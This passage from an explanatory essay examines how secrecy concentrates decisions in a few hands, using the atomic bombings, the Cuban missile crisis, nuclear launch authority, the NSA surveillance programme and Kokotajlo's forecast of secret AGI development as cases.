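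There is better evidence for how the atomic bombing stopped. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready earlier than expected and that the air force could use it within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". It isn't clear exactly when Marshall wrote his note, but it matches what Truman told the cabinet. Groves later tried to claim credit for the halt, although at the time he was doing all he could to have the next bomb ready.

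Truman had taken back the decision, as the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can once she knows the facts. On Wellerstein's reading, he kept control of the bomb afterwards to make sure nobody used it again, and later presidents inherited that control.

### How far other historians agree

The weaker claim, that Truman never weighed whether to use the bomb, had wide support before Wellerstein's book. Malloy wrote in 2009 that there was no evidence of any senior American considering the question. Senior Americans argued about where, when and how to use it. *Not Even Past* says that the most anyone can claim with certainty is that Truman didn't stop a process already under way. *J. Samuel Walker's Interview* records the historian calling it a myth that Truman had to choose between the bomb and an invasion that would have cost hundreds of thousands of lives. This doesn't address who decided,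 but it removes the dilemma that the conventional story depends on.

The claim about what Truman misunderstood is newer, and most of the published reactions so far come from reviewers. Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, finds it compelling and complains mainly that the book hurries through the years from 1945 to 1950. Lauder, a former American intelligence official, thinks Wellerstein makes a strong case about the target. His review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, describes Truman's part as "deciding without actually choosing", a phrase from an older article about the hydrogen bomb. Cirincione, in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?*, goes as far as Wellerstein and writes that Truman didn't order the bombings but did stop them. The historians Michael Gordin and Richard Rhodes have also praised the book, but in endorsements that Wellerstein chose for his own website.

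Peter Kuznick, a historian who is very critical of the bombings, writes that Truman authorised them. That is compatible with much of Wellerstein's evidence, if knowingly letting subordinates go ahead counts as authorising. Wellerstein calls his account an interpretation and doesn't expect it to be the last word. The halt and the lack of a presidential order are well documented, but Wellerstein's view of the target rests heavily on how literally one reads a single journal entry.

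Whichever reading is right, the president had the formal power to prevent the bombings, and his subordinates made the decisions that determined their form. Bush and Conant designed the programme, the Target Committee chose city centres, Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, and Stimson and Marshall approved the order.

### The scientists who objected

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. Franck took their report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Instead, the four scientists on the Interim Committee's panel considered the idea of a demonstration. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but wrote that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end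 the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one reason for creating the panel had been to calm discontent among the scientists, because its members could tell their staff that the committee had met and had let them speak freely.

Bard was better placed to object, as one of the Interim Committee's eight members. In late June he wrote a memorandum urging two or three days' warning for Japan. It didn't change the plan. Bard had no veto, and the committee had already given its advice.

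Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously in 1939, tried to reach the president directly. In July he and 69 others in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, which ran through Groves's organisation. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. Kuznick says only that the scientists' warnings in general reached Truman's closest advisers, "if not the President himself".

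Objectors thus had to send their arguments through the people they disagreed with. They had also lost most of the power they might once have had by refusing to work. If Szilard's co-signers had all refused in 1942, they might have badly delayed the project, but by July 1945 the bombs were nearly finished and the military could use them without further help from Chicago.

### Britain and India

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, decided much more deliberately whether Britain should build a bomb. In October 1946 two of his senior ministers, Hugh Dalton at the Treasury and Stafford Cripps at the Board of Trade, objected to the cost of a plant for enriching uranium. Attlee left them both off a new committee of six ministers, including himself, which approved the bomb in January 1947. The full Cabinet never voted on it, and Parliament found out in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question.

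A chancellor who objects to the cost of a weapon can usually do a lot to obstruct it. As prime minister, Attlee avoided this by choosing who would take part in the decision, so he controlled how many people could veto his plan. Six people agreed, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared decision than it would be if someone else had chosen them.

Even fewer people took part in India's decision to carry out its first nuclear test, in May 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi discussed it with a handful of scientists and advisers but did not put it to the full cabinet for a decision. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the design work, recalled five people meeting with her. By his account, one adviser objected because of the economic consequences and another thought it was too soon. Gandhi, who had the formal power to decide and knew what she was approving, overruled them and told them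 the test would go ahead on schedule. Truman made no comparable decision until 10 August 1945, after both bombs had been dropped.

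## How many people decided in the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island, and on the thirteenth day of the crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Each man made his side's main decisions himself, after talking to ten to twenty other people. Presidents had kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves since August 1945, when Truman halted the atomic bombing. But on 27 October, the most dangerous day, two Soviet generals ordered an American plane shot down without asking Khrushchev, and a Soviet submarine captain may have called for a nuclear torpedo.

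### Thirteen members and one decider

Kennedy's advisers met as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which he formally created on 22 October in *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962). He made himself chairman and named twelve other regular members: the vice-president, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, the attorney general (his brother Robert), the director of central intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officials at State and Defense, an ambassador-at-large, and two White House aides.

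Attendance at meetings varied. The State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* for 23 October lists eleven people, including a State Department official who wasn't a member. A photograph from 29 October, with a caption published by the diplomatic history association ADST, shows all thirteen members and three guests.

By the time Kennedy signed the memorandum, the group had been meeting for six days and he had already chosen the blockade. In his secret recordings from 16 October, the first day, the advisers talk mostly about bombing, and Kennedy expected to destroy at least the missiles. Over the next few days Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and others argued for a blockade, which would give Khrushchev time to back down before anyone was killed. Robert Kennedy disliked the idea of a surprise attack by a large country on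 a small one. In his book *Thirteen Days* (1969), one chapter heading refers to a majority for a blockade, and the next heading is "It was now up to one single man."

The Joint Chiefs still wanted an air strike when they met Kennedy on 19 October. He chose the blockade the next day. He told congressional leaders about it on the 22nd, shortly before announcing it on television. Some of them wanted an invasion instead, but he had not asked for their consent.

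Most of the ExComm agreed with Kennedy about the blockade, so by Dahl's test that decision is poor evidence that he controlled the outcome. The meetings of 27 October are better evidence, because most of his advisers disagreed with him. Khrushchev had implied in a private letter on the 26th that he would remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On the tapes Kennedy repeatedly says that most of the world would think this a fair trade, while his advisers warn that it would betray an ally. Burr and Nuti write in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that their opposition only "toughened his determination".

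According to the official minutes, the State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), McNamara recommended calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel, on the evening of 27 October, and the president approved. The advisers still had real influence. If Kennedy had had to decide on 16 October, he would probably have bombed Cuba, but four days of argument helped change his mind.

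### The promise about Turkey

After the ExComm meeting on 27 October, a smaller group went to President Kennedy's office. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that Robert Kennedy give the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a letter promising not to invade Cuba, and add orally that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that everyone present agreed at once to tell nobody outside the room.

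Participants disagreed about how many people had been there. In the accounts collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, Bundy counted nine, while Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, spoke of six. Rusk named five in his memoir. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew besides himself and his brother. Burr and Nuti accept Bundy's nine, all members of the ExComm.

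If they are right, four members didn't know: Vice-President Lyndon Johnson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Taylor, the country's most senior military officer, was therefore advising on a possible war without knowing what the president had offered to prevent it. Kennedy kept members out of the decision by holding a second meeting after the committee's meeting ended, much as Attlee had excluded two reluctant ministers by leaving them off a new committee.

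The allies didn't know about the deal either. Robert Kennedy admitted to Dobrynin that NATO's council had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, and that announcing their withdrawal without consulting it would badly damage the alliance. NATO and the Turkish government were supposed to have a say, but the United States made the promise first and spent the following months persuading Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that the missiles were obsolete and that submarines would protect both countries better. When the Italian prime minister asked President Kennedy and McNamara about a deal with the Soviets, both denied it.

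The American side also meant to leave no document. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement in a private letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back to Dobrynin, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts. But Dobrynin was reporting to Moscow, and his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) records that the president had confirmed an "understanding" about the bases.

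McNamara and Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal. Robert Kennedy's memoir revealed in 1969 that he had discussed the Jupiters with Dobrynin, but it presented their removal as something the president had already planned. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found a "hedged promise" in declassified papers. Then, in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Time essay for the twentieth anniversary, former officials defended the secrecy but still denied that the assurance was part of a bargain. The deal had been kept secret for more than 26 years when Sorensen confessed, at a conference in Moscow in January 1989, that he had edited the memoir. Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and Sorensen had taken that out.

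An even smaller group, perhaps only three people, knew how much further Kennedy might go if Khrushchev refused the private offer. Rusk said in 1987 that he and Kennedy had prepared a statement in which the UN secretary-general would publicly propose the trade if the private offer failed. He said the only other person who knew was Andrew Cordier, a former UN official who was to pass the statement on. There is little evidence for this apart from Rusk's memory.

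### Khrushchev and the Presidium

On paper, the Soviet Union had a more collective system. The Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the crisis repeatedly, and its members could vote to remove Khrushchev, as they did two years later. The surviving minutes of its meetings are rough notes, so they may leave out private objections.

Khrushchev summoned the Presidium on the evening of 22 October. Fursenko (2006), in *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*, reports that the deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, had to ask a colleague why they were meeting. The most dangerous question that night was what General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, would be allowed to do if the Americans landed. *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) records a suggestion to let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault, but not the long-range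 missiles without further orders. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, urged his colleagues to wait, because such an order might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. They waited, which is the clearest case in these minutes of somebody other than Khrushchev changing the outcome.

Afterwards, Khrushchev changed his position three times in four days, and his colleagues agreed every time. On 25 October he proposed trading the missiles for a promise not to attack Cuba. *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) records that all the members and secretaries supported him. Two days later he also wanted the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan removed. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) lists 22 people in the room, including three note-takers, and records that all the comrades spoke in favour before he dictated the letter to Kennedy. The demand about Pakistan was later dropped.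 On the 28th he dictated another letter, agreeing to dismantle the missiles.

Everyone else changed their minds on the same days as Khrushchev, so he probably decided and they endorsed it. They may have limited him in ways the notes don't show, since a leader who expects resistance to a proposal may never make it. But unlike Kennedy on the 27th, Khrushchev didn't have to argue against most of the people in the room.

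The notes also cast some doubt on how much the Jupiter promise mattered. In *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev's agreement to dismantle the missiles appears before Dobrynin's report of his meeting with Robert Kennedy. If the notes follow the order of the meeting, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before the Presidium discussed the promise.

Neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy gave the country hosting his missiles a say in withdrawing them. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, got a letter explaining what Khrushchev had already decided. Moscow also wanted inspectors to check in Cuba that the missiles were gone, but Castro blocked this by refusing to let them in.

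### Two generals and a spy plane

On the morning of 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane flew over eastern Cuba, where Soviet troops had just moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo. Soviet officers feared that the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, had photographed them. Pliev had asked Malinovsky more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes, but Malinovsky hadn't answered.

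Pliev was ill and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, were at headquarters. In Garbuz's account, published by the National Security Archive (2008), they could not find Pliev and had no time to reach Moscow. Grechko thought briefly and said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves." A missile crew near the town of Banes carried out the order and killed Anderson.

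Malinovsky (1962) reported the U-2 shootdown to Khrushchev the next morning. Khrushchev had formal authority over Grechko but couldn't use it on a decision he didn't know about. Control had moved down the hierarchy because the decision was made in haste, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when a superior has no time to investigate.

Kennedy stopped the incident from escalating. Earlier in the week the ExComm had agreed that American planes would destroy any missile site that shot down a U-2. On the 27th he put the attack off. Grechko and Garbuz had killed a pilot and made war more likely, but starting one would have taken a further decision in Washington.

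### The disputed story of submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. Their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface, and the State Department told the Soviet foreign ministry about this. The submarine commanders later said the message never reached them.

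In the popular version, American destroyers were dropping these charges on submarine B-59 when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and saved the world by refusing his consent.

Evidence collected by the National Security Archive (2022) supports a messier account, in which B-59 had already surfaced at night because its batteries were flat. American planes flew about 20 or 30 metres above it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky, blinded and shocked, ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

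Arkhipov gave only one public account, in 1997, and it doesn't mention anyone ordering a launch or him refusing one. He said only that the captain could have instinctively dived and then taken the firing for an attack. He had reason to protect the navy's reputation. But the people who gave the more dramatic accounts didn't see the exchange on the conning tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, was commanding another submarine at the time. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, also places the danger after B-59 had surfaced. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he gives much of the credit to Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old American ensign on the destroyer *Cony*.

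It is uncertain whose consent Savitsky needed. Arms Control Wonk names three people with a vote (Savitsky, Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov). The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that on the other three submarines, only two officers had to agree. Both are later retellings, and they can't be checked against a written rule because the captains received their instructions orally. Arkhipov held a veto if all three officers had to agree, but if Savitsky alone could order a launch, Arkhipov only talked him out of it, and a more stubborn captain could have ignored him.

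In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Radchenko thinks the story rests on contradictory memories. He endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war through Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". That seems fair for a full nuclear war, since Kennedy would still have had to choose his response. But the episode was dangerous, because a nuclear attack on American ships would have been far harder to ignore than the loss of one plane.

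### Authority in the hands of commanders

American commanders also had some authority to use nuclear weapons without asking the president, because a Soviet strike might kill him or cut his communications before he could order a reply. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 that gave top commanders advance permission, known as *predelegation*, to use the weapons in specified emergencies.

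The conditions were narrow. The National Security Archive's account of Eisenhower's instructions gives examples in which the Soviet Union had launched missiles at the United States or suddenly attacked major American forces in Europe, and nobody could reach the president. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. Eisenhower worried that they would pass the authority further down, and a record of his discussions shows him insisting that they not do so without specific presidential approval. Parts of the instructions are still secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the papers suggest Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force, and that it was unclear how widely the authority extended.

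Radchenko concludes that Pliev probably did not have similar authority. A draft order from September 1962 would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, but nobody signed or sent it. After 22 October, according to Radchenko, Moscow repeatedly forbade him to use these weapons.

Some people without permission to use nuclear weapons were physically able to fire them. Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that when another U-2 strayed over Siberia on 27 October, the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Little except their own discipline kept the pilots from firing.

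Few people decided policy, if "decided" means choosing among the options. One man on each side did that, and at most nine Americans knew the full terms of the offer. The claim that many more people could have started a war needs qualifying. Probably dozens of people, including a few generals and some submarine officers and pilots, were at some point able to fire a shot that could have begun one. None of them could have made the leaders retaliate, but a leader would have had little real choice if the shot did enough damage. The few commanders with predelegated authority might also have acted if there was no leader left to ask.

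### Who can launch American nuclear weapons now

The United States has since made it much harder for anyone below the president to launch. It fitted many weapons with locks that crews can't open without a code from higher up. Radchenko considers unauthorised launches practically unthinkable now. The public record on predelegation is less clear. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, said that President Bill Clinton withdrew the authority in the early 1990s, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times cited sources who said some elements of it had survived.

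The president can order a nuclear strike alone. He would normally talk to his advisers first, if there were time, but he doesn't need their agreement, and the secretary of defence can't veto the order. To give the order, he contacts the Pentagon's command centre, where an officer reads out a challenge code. The president proves who he is by answering with the matching code from a card that he or an aide keeps nearby. Nobody in the process has the job of checking whether the order is wise. The command centre then sends the order to the crews, and the first land-based missiles could leave within minutes.

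Officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought unlawful. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. If a commander refused, the president could try to dismiss him and give the order to his deputy. Refusing is harder for the crews, who can see that the code is valid but not why the order was given. According to Blair, five crews control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two of them are enough to launch the missiles. Stopping a launch would therefore require at least four crews to refuse.

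Reformers have concentrated on first use of nuclear weapons by the United States. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 that would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it, and they have reintroduced it several times since, including in 2025. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a smaller change in 2018, which would require the secretary of defence to certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Neither proposal had become law by 2026. Either would need a president willing to sign a limit on his own power, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

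Opponents argue that requiring another signature could delay the response to an attack and make enemies doubt that it would come. This objection is serious when missiles may land within half an hour, but much weaker for a first strike, because the president would usually choose the moment. Kennedy took four days to choose a blockade over bombing, long enough to consult two more officials or even Congress, though Congress would have had to keep the secret until he was ready to announce it.

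## How does secrecy reduce the number of people who decide?

Secrecy can take away a person's say in a decision even if her rank and formal powers stay the same. President Kennedy could offer to remove the missiles from Turkey without arguing with his vice-president or his most senior general, because neither knew about the offer. Secret programmes routinely exclude people from decisions through two rules. *Compartmentalisation* divides the work so that each person knows only part of it. *Need-to-know* limits information to people whose task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance.

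Both rules are meant to prevent leaks, but they also exclude people who could object. Legislators can't refuse to fund a project they don't know about. People who each know part of a secret can't easily work out together that something is wrong, because discussing it would break the rules. Whoever grants access can leave out a likely opponent and say only that he didn't need to know. Leaders also have a respectable reason not to ask outside experts for a second opinion, because the experts might leak the secret.

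Suppose, for illustration, that each person admitted to a secret has a 5% chance of spotting a serious mistake in the plan and a 1% chance of leaking it. With 3 people, there is a 14% chance that at least one spots the mistake and a 3% chance that at least one leaks. With 64 people, the chances rise to 96% and 47%. This assumes that people act independently, which they won't if one official picked them all for their loyalty. But the example shows why a leader who fears leaks more than mistakes will keep the group small.

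### Hiding the bomb from Congress

Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that each man on the Manhattan Project should know everything he needed to do his job and nothing else. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they had no chance to object to it.

Congress was in much the same position. Bush was afraid that no appropriations committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. At first the administration paid for the project with money that Congress had voted for other things, but by 1944 this was no longer enough. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who has studied the episode, says that Stimson and Bush went to the leaders of each chamber, bringing Marshall with them to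 the House, and asked for money that nobody would notice. The leaders put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production".

Seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew that the money was for the atomic bomb. Edmondson read the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about it. Those who knew could in theory have refused, but they got their facts from the men asking for the money. Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of nuclear fission before his briefing. A caller invited another senator an hour beforehand and told him not to tell even his own staff where he was going.

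Some members of Congress did get suspicious. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste, noticed that officials kept refusing to let him into the uranium works at Oak Ridge. He kept asking until Roosevelt personally approved a visit for him and a few other congressmen. Edmondson thinks Roosevelt died before the trip, so Truman had to approve it too. Earlier, as a senator, Truman had also investigated military waste, and Stimson had asked him to take the project on trust. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, recalled catching one of the small group who knew about the project talking to a reporter, who had apparently learned the secret. The reporter didn't write about it after Rayburn told him that a good American wouldn't.

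The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### Telling eight legislators

Congress later wrote a version of this practice into law. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) describes a 1980 statute that lets the president limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each chamber's intelligence committee. The president must determine that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make the limit essential.

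A similar rule covers *special access programmes*, secret projects with tighter limits on access than their classification alone would require. The Pentagon normally reports on these programmes to the congressional defence committees. For the most sensitive ones, the secretary of defence can give details only to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

The legislators briefed on a programme under these rules can't veto it, because the law requires the executive to inform them but not to get their consent. Congress could cut off the money by majority vote, but almost none of its members would know the programme existed. Those who do know can complain to the officials who briefed them, but they can't tell their colleagues what the complaint is about.

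### One lawyer at the Justice Department

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without a court order, although a 1978 law appeared to require one. The inspectors general of five agencies later investigated how this happened, and much of their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is about who had been allowed to know about the program.

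Bush personally decided every request to brief someone who wasn't involved in running the programme. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, learned of it on the day he certified that it was legal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law allows, usually has several lawyers check an opinion. Until May 2003 only one of its lawyers, John Yoo, knew about the programme, so nobody else in the office checked his opinions on it. Yoo's supervisor found out from the news, after leaving the job. Ashcroft asked the White House for permission to brief his deputy and his chief of staff, but didn't get it.

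Yet thousands of people knew something about the programme. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a leaked draft, counts 3,033 people whom the agency had cleared by January 2007, including more than 190 in the first month. About 94% of them worked for the NSA, the CIA or the FBI. The Justice Department had 64, Congress 60, the surveillance court 14 and the White House 14. These totals include people cleared after the press revealed the programme. The government still found plenty of people to carry out the work, and secrecy mostly excluded people whose job was to check whether it should be done.

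Even the people who carried out the NSA programme knew only parts of it. Most of the agency's operations staff had no access to the presidential authorisation they were carrying out, and an internal investigation found that this was a primary cause of two early violations. At first, the CIA analysts who wrote the threat assessments used to justify renewing the programme didn't know what the assessments were for. Telephone companies agreed to help without officially knowing that their competitors had agreed too.

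The NSA's internal overseers also had trouble getting information about the programme. Its inspector general, who took office in April 2002, recalls in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* that the director, Michael Hayden, did not tell him about it until four months later. The agency's general counsel asked to read Yoo's legal opinion. According to notes on the leaked draft in emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), the vice-president's lawyer, David Addington, refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line.

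The legal position changed after the White House let a few more lawyers into the programme. When Yoo left in 2003, it chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as the attorney general's adviser on the programme. Philbin persuaded Addington to let in Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and at Goldsmith's request the White House then let in James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. The new lawyers found that Yoo had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. He had also left out a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. That section suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime, but Yoo had argued that it didn't.

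In March 2004 Comey, who was standing in for the seriously ill Ashcroft, refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed it anyway, and his White House counsel certified it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted letters of resignation. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each told Bush about their objections in person. By Comey's account, Bush hadn't been fully informed of them until then, although White House staff had known for weeks. Five days later Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the Justice Department thought had no legal basis.

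The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on a single lawyer had been "extraordinary and inappropriate", and that the White House's limits on access had prevented the department from doing its job. The legal problems came to light soon after other lawyers could look for them, which strongly supports this conclusion. But Yoo, Addington and Ashcroft declined to be interviewed or didn't reply, so the report lacks their side. The NSA's own inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse.

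Congress was a weaker check than the three lawyers. Hayden briefed four members in October 2001, and said that nobody at any briefing suggested stopping the programme. But Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. During the dispute in March 2004, the White House called in the Gang of Eight but invited nobody from the Justice Department. The White House counsel recorded a consensus that the programme should continue, but three of the eight later denied that there had been one. Because the meeting was secret, it is hard to establish who was right. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, who became director of national intelligence in 2009, thought the programme wasn't covert action and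 that the administration therefore shouldn't have notified only the eight.

### Spies, leaks and whistleblowers

Secrecy might not limit decisions to a few people for long, because large secrets are hard to keep. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, and Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, passed its designs to Moscow.

But espionage spreads knowledge to people outside the institution who have no power over its decisions. Stalin knew more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress did, but this gave him no say in whether the United States used it. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the legislature that was supposed to oversee it, even though spies passed the secret to the Soviet Union, the country project officials most wanted to keep it from after the war.

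Leaks to the public are more useful, because voters, courts and legislators can act on them. The New York Times revealed the surveillance programme in December 2005. One of its sources, Thomas Tamm, was a Justice Department lawyer who had never had access to the programme and couldn't describe its full scope. In 2007 the government moved the interception under the surveillance court. The White House said it had worked on this change for two years, so the work may have begun before the story appeared. Congress then debated the subject openly, which brought more people into the decision, and in 2008 it gave the government broader powers of interception than Bush had claimed for the programme he had acknowledged.

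The leak also came four years after the programme began, and the newspaper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. The NSA's draft account of who had known became public only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked it (*Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). Whistleblowing can end a long-running secret programme or make it lawful, but it is much less likely to stop a decision that takes a week.

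### Kokotajlo's few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks transformative AI will probably begin as a secret of this kind. His argument, which the project published in April 2025 as *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, concerns AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that a company that built such a system would, by default, hide it for some months while using it to build better ones. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and governments shutting them down. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do.

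A few dozen people would then investigate whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group would also decide which uses to allow and whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. It would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each one might leak.

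Kokotajlo expects even self-interested company leaders to tell the president about the project. If they hid it from him and an employee told him, he might shut it down. If he already knew and had agreed to keep the secret, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Telling him would add a powerful person to the group, but he wouldn't have the expertise to judge whether the AI was safe.

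Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in these forecasts. The surveillance programme supports his forecast about outside advice, because a White House that wouldn't let the deputy attorney general into the programme is unlikely to let in many academics. It also suggests that "a few dozen" could be too high, since for over a year and a half only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew about the programme. But secrecy is harder for AI companies than for intelligence agencies, because AI researchers move to competitors and take what they know with them, and the companies need customers, who will pay only for models they can use. Kokotajlo also accepts that secrecy would be difficult if a system had to learn from millions of interactions with customers.

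The documentary evidence about AI companies is much thinner than his forecast. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security against spies and used "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation in which staff could discuss a new project only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. Under OpenAI's staged procedure of November 2026, staff may also use a model before anyone else can. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it.

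A company can disclose that a model exists without letting outsiders use it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Outsiders knew roughly what the model could do but couldn't test it. When a company gives a model to selected users instead, some outsiders can test it, but the company chooses them and can usually cut them off. These practices show that AI companies can already limit who knows what their models can do, though not that any company has hidden a decisive advance from its own board or government.

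### What secrecy protects

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Stolen weights are in one way worse than stolen bomb designs, because a thief with enough computers could use them almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union still needed four years after 1945 to make the materials and test a bomb. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's weights. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at the big AI companies have told him that China has probably already broken in and could take what it wanted. This claim is second-hand, but if it is true, strict secrecy would repeat the Manhattan Project's failure by hiding the work from the public but not from the main rival.

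Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to protect the weights but disclose much of the rest. They would publish their best internal models' scores on tests of ability, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use these models under heavy monitoring, without giving them the weights. They would also publish a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, and let their employees criticise it in public without approval. He once opposed openness because he thought it would make competitors race harder, but now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. This argument is more convincing for China than for other American companies, which probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos and could learn a lot from what a competitor published.

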